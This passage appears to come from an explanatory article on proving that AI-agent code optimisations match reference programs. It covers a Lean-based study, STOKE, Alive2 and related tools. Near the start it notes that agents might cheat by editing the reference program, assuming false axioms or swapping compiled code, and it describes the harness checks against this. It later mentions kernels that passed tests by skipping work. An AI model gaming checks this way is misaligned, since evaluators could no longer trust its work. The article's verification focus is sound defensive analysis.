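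To be proved equal to the old program, the new one must repeat its mistakes. A rewrite that corrected the value of 0! in PIE's factorial program could not be proved equal unless the theorem excluded n = 0. Equality can also be stricter than the contract. Program A works up to n = 1,000,004, so a rewrite that trimmed its table to the contract's limit of 1,000,000 would not be equal to A. The theorem therefore needs the input contract as a condition. For the standalone functions in their study, Ye and colleagues required equality only on the inputs that each task permits.

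An agent might also try to cheat, for example by editing the reference program or assuming something false. The team's software therefore inserts each submission into a fresh copy of the code, with the reference unchanged, and allows only Lean's three standard axioms. It also stops the agent from attaching different compiled code to the function it has proved correct. The evaluator still has to trust Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime.

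### Searching with tests and validating afterwards

Researchers were searching for fast code and then proving it correct before large language models existed. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) presented STOKE, which makes random changes to short sequences of processor instructions. STOKE scores each candidate by combining a penalty for wrong output with an estimate of running time. It always keeps a change that lowers the score and sometimes keeps one that raises it, because the search may have to go through a worse program to reach a better one.

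An automated solver can check whether two such sequences are equivalent, but it ran fewer than 100 checks per second, too few for a random search. STOKE could run almost 500,000 tests per second, so it used tests (32 by default) to guide the search and called the solver only when a candidate passed them all. If the solver found an input on which the programs differed, STOKE added that input to the tests. For a multiplication routine from the OpenSSL encryption library, STOKE found a version 1.6 times as fast as the output of GCC at its `-O3` setting, and the solver proved it equivalent to the original.

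STOKE penalises wrong output by counting incorrect bits, which can mislead its search. One task was to round a number up to the next power of two. The answer always has exactly one bit set to 1, so a program that always returns zero gets only one bit wrong per test. Schkufza and colleagues call such programs "deceptively attractive". STOKE failed to build a correct program from scratch for this task, although it could improve the existing one.

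STOKE handled only code without loops, so it could not have compared A and B, which fill their tables in loops.

### How an agent proved a new algorithm

One of the functions that Ye and colleagues gave their agents finds the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list. In the list 2, 5, 3, 4, the longest is 2, 3, 4, so the answer is 3. The reference program goes through the list and tries both taking and skipping each number. Let L(list, p) be the longest increasing subsequence that uses only numbers from the list and starts above p. For an empty list, L is 0. For a list that starts with x and continues with a shorter list, called rest,

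L(x + rest, p) = max(1 + L(rest, x), L(rest, p)) if x > p, and L(rest, p) otherwise.

The search starts with no value for p, so any number may come first. On an increasing list of 20 numbers, it follows about a million branches.

The agent's rewrite works backwards from the end of the list and stores, for each number, the length of the longest increasing subsequence that starts there. Each entry is 1 plus the largest entry for a bigger number later in the list.

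| Number | Bigger numbers after it | Table entry |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | 1 |
| 3 | 4 (entry 1) | 2 |
| 5 | none | 1 |
| 2 | 5 (entry 1), 3 (entry 2), 4 (entry 1) | 3 |

The largest entry, 3, is the answer. For 20 increasing numbers, the rewrite looks at 210 entries in total.

To prove the two programs equal, the agent had to connect the table to the recursion. Let Q(list, p) be the largest table entry for a number above p, or 0 if there is none. The agent proved that Q(list, p) = L(list, p) for every list and every p, by induction on the list:

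1. For an empty list, both sides are 0.
2. Suppose the two sides agree on rest for every p. The new table entry for x is 1 + Q(rest, x), which equals 1 + L(rest, x), the value of taking x.
3. If x > p, then Q(x + rest, p) is the larger of that entry and Q(rest, p). This is the larger of taking x and skipping it, as in the recursion.
4. If x is not above p, both programs ignore x, and both sides equal L(rest, p).

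The statement has to cover every p because taking x changes p to x. A proof that covered only the starting case would fail at step 2.

The theorem holds for lists of any length. If the rewrite had kept only the last 1,000 table entries, its answer would be wrong for an increasing list of 1,001 numbers, and step 2 would fail. On the 261 inputs used for timing, the actual rewrite was about 4,468 times as fast as the reference program.

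### Results on 189 functions

This function comes from Verina, a collection of 189 short Lean programs written for correctness instead of speed. Ye and colleagues gave each one to an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, without showing it the timing inputs. They retried 54 functions once because the agent's first version was no faster. After these retries, the agents had produced faster, proved rewrites of 156 functions (82.5%).

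The geometric mean speedup over all 189 functions was 1.851× and the median was 1.117×, counting each function without a faster rewrite as 1.0×. A few very large gains account for much of the difference between the two. The largest, 128,292×, came from replacing a loop that adds up numbers with a formula, and it alone raises the geometric mean by about 6%. Only 38 functions became more than twice as fast.

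Many of the other gains were small. Judging by the median, about 60 of the 156 improvements were speedups of 1.117 times or less. The team alternated the two programs over nine paired trials to limit timing noise, but counted any speedup above 1 as an improvement. Noise may therefore explain some of the smallest ones.

Some of the rewrites save time by omitting work. One function looks for a number that makes up more than half of a list. The reference program counts every number in the list before it looks for a winner, while the rewrite stops as soon as one count passes the halfway mark and is 3.74 times as fast. The agent proved that the counts of two different numbers can't add up to more than the length of the list, so no other number could also pass halfway. The Datasets patch that reads only three row numbers also stops early, but it can't be proved correct because it fails on the list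 0, 1, 2, 7, 4.

### Results on whole applications

Few complete applications exist in Lean, so Ye and colleagues built Aqueduct, which translates C, C++, Go and Rust programs into Lean. Agents write several versions of each translation, compare them with the original program by differential testing, and then repair the most faithful one. The team translated 40 programs and optimised 17 of the translations, letting the agents choose which functions to rewrite.

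The agents produced 92 proved rewrites. To measure their effect, the team timed three typical uses of each application, 51 scenarios in all.

| | Rewritten functions | Application scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Faster than the Lean port | 92 of 92 | 47 of 51 |
| Geometric mean speedup over the port | 1.864 | 1.120 |
| Median speedup over the port | 1.402 | 1.077 |
| Faster than the original program | 15 of 92 | 3 of 51 |
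| Median speedup over the original | 0.217 | 0.160 |

The gains shrink because an application spends most of its time outside the rewritten functions. If those functions take 23% of the running time and become 1.864 times as fast, the whole application becomes only about 1.12 times as fast.

The comparison with the original programs matters more to their users. In the median scenario, the optimised Lean application took about six times as long as the C or Rust original, because the Lean port was so much slower before optimisation.

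The proofs also show only that the optimised Lean code matches the translated Lean code. Tests are the only link between the translation and the original program. Across all 40 programs, the translations passed 87.68% of the hidden tests that the originals passed. For the file archiver 7zip, the figure was 62.74%. If an agent shortened an array while translating a program, the optimised code would be proved to match the faulty translation and would keep the fault.

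### A condition that makes the short table correct

A shortcut that works on some inputs can become a legitimate optimisation if the program checks for those inputs. Ye and colleagues call this a guarded replacement. Suppose g is a fast program that is correct only when a condition P holds. The replacement h checks the condition first:

h(x) = g(x) if P(x) is true, and h(x) = f(x) otherwise.

The agent only has to prove that f(x) = g(x) whenever P(x) is true. Then h equals f everywhere, because h uses g when P(x) is true and f otherwise.

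For the prime problem, P is "n is at most 10,000", g uses B's short table and f uses A's full one:

```cpp
int largestPrime(int n) {
    if (n <= 10000) return smallTable(n);   // B's table
    return fullTable(n);                    // A's table
}
```

The proof has to show that the two tables agree on every entry up to 10,000. They do, because B crosses out the multiples of every prime up to 100, and any composite number up to 10,000 has a prime factor no greater than 100. To have Lean check this, someone would first have to write both functions in Lean.

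The program is now correct for every permitted n, but faster only when n is small. With the timings assumed in the constructed example, a call takes 1.02 milliseconds with the short table and 3.75 milliseconds with the full one. The overall speedup, total old time divided by total new time, depends on how often each case occurs.

| Calls with n up to 10,000 | Overall speedup |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3.7 |
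| 90% | 2.9 |
| 50% | 1.6 |
| 1% | 1.01 |

If every n from 2 to 1,000,000 is equally likely, about 1% of calls use the short table, and the guard is hardly worth adding. If the callers guarantee that n never exceeds 10,000, they can use the short version alone, and the same proof covers it. For most mixtures of inputs, Program C would be better than the guard because it fills the table only as far as n, which also saves time on values between 10,000 and the limit.

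Ye and colleagues did not measure how much speed such conditions could add. They hid the timing inputs from the agents and required rewrites to match the reference on every input.

### What the proof leaves out

A proof of equivalence does not show that a rewrite is faster. One rewrite in the study changes a function that computes powers of ten so that it returns immediately when the exponent is zero. It ran 9.29 times as fast as the port on a set of inputs that included zero. The rewrite is correct for every exponent, but a user who never computes the zeroth power would see little or none of that gain. An evaluator still has to time a proved rewrite on realistic inputs.

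The proofs cover only functions whose whole behaviour can be described in Lean, which excludes functions that read files, use the network or call code in other languages. Ye and colleagues suggest modelling such operations as a list of requests and responses, and proving that both programs make the same requests when they receive the same responses. Programs that run several tasks at once would also need a model of the orders in which those tasks can interact.

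Strict equality is also too demanding for much numerical code, because changing the order of a sum can change its rounding. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. Many GPU kernels reorder sums to run in parallel, so a proof of exact equality would fail even when their results are accurate enough. A proof can instead show that the two results stay within a stated error. Someone has to specify that bound, and a loose one could let a kernel skip the calculation, as happened with the softmax kernels that passed KernelBench's tests.

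Requiring a proof may also make the final program slower. When a proof attempt fails, the agent can't tell whether the rewrite is wrong or the argument is incomplete, so it may give up on a correct but complicated program and settle for a simpler one. The study had no matching runs without the proof requirement, so it can't show how often this happened.

### Automatic equivalence checkers

Some tools try to decide equivalence without anyone writing a proof. The best known for compiler work is Alive2, which compares two versions of a function in LLVM's intermediate representation, the form in which that compiler optimises programs. It turns both versions into logical formulas, and a solver searches for an input on which the versions differ.

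Alive2 checks refinement, a weaker relation than equality. As Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, the new function must return the same value wherever the old one returns a well-defined value. It may do anything where the old function has undefined behaviour. Compilers rely on this freedom, so a test of strict equality would reject many valid optimisations.

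The checker may also run out of time on complicated arithmetic, and it follows loops only for a fixed number of passes. The outer loop that fills A's table runs 999 times before the program reads n. A check that followed only the first eight passes would never reach the point where A and B give different answers.

Ye and colleagues argue that automatic checks are inadequate. They write that Alive2 accepts only 38.2% of the test programs in one study, and that another system has a false-acceptance rate of 33.8%.

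Taneja, Laird and colleagues (2024) report the 38.2% figure in *LLM-Vectorizer*. They asked GPT-4 to rewrite 149 short loops with vector instructions, which process eight numbers at a time. They ran each rewrite and the original on random inputs, then used Alive2 to check the rewrites whose outputs matched.

| Result | Programs |
|---|---|
| Failed the random tests | 24 |
| Passed the tests, but Alive2 found a difference | 37 |
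| Passed the tests, but Alive2 could not decide | 31 |
| Passed the tests, and Alive2 found them equivalent | 57 |

The 57 programs in the last row make up the 38.2%. Of the rest, only the 31 undecided programs, about a fifth of the total, could be correct rewrites that the checker failed to prove. For anyone who relies on tests, the more striking result is that Alive2 refuted 37 (30%) of the 125 programs that had passed them.

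Some of those 37 might still give correct answers in practice. In one, the original loop reads an array only when a condition holds, while the rewrite reads and adds eight of its values every time. This can cause undefined behaviour that never shows up in an ordinary run. For the 57 acceptances, Taneja and colleagues assumed that the arrays don't overlap and that the number of loop passes is a multiple of the vector width, and they checked only a single pass of each vectorised loop.

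The 33.8% figure comes from the T-LLM Compiler, a 2026 system that combines a bounded checker for C programs with a language model acting as a judge. Ye and colleagues do not say whether it is the share of wrong rewrites that the system accepts or the share of accepted rewrites that are wrong. Either rate would be far too high for choosing among many fast candidates. The figure does not apply to checkers such as Alive2 that do not use a language model as a judge.

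A strict checker can keep out wrong rewrites, but the resulting programs may still gain little speed. Singh, Feng and Saha (2026), in *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization*, trained a language model to postpone calculations until a program needs their results, and accepted a rewrite only if it passed Alive2's checks. They observed no changes in program behaviour, but only 9.8% of the benchmark programs ran at least as fast as the versions produced by the hand-written optimiser that had supplied the training examples.

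Combining a language model with Lean can settle many of the cases that an automatic checker leaves open. Liao and colleagues' system, Trivet, works on a proof and a counterexample at the same time, and Lean checks whichever the model finds first. A counterexample shows that the rewrite is wrong, which a failed proof does not. On 148 small compiler rewrites, Trivet proved all 74 valid ones and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. The valid ones included 10 on which Alive2 had run out of time. However, Trivet handles only a restricted class of loops, and the rewrites tested are far smaller than a typical contest program.
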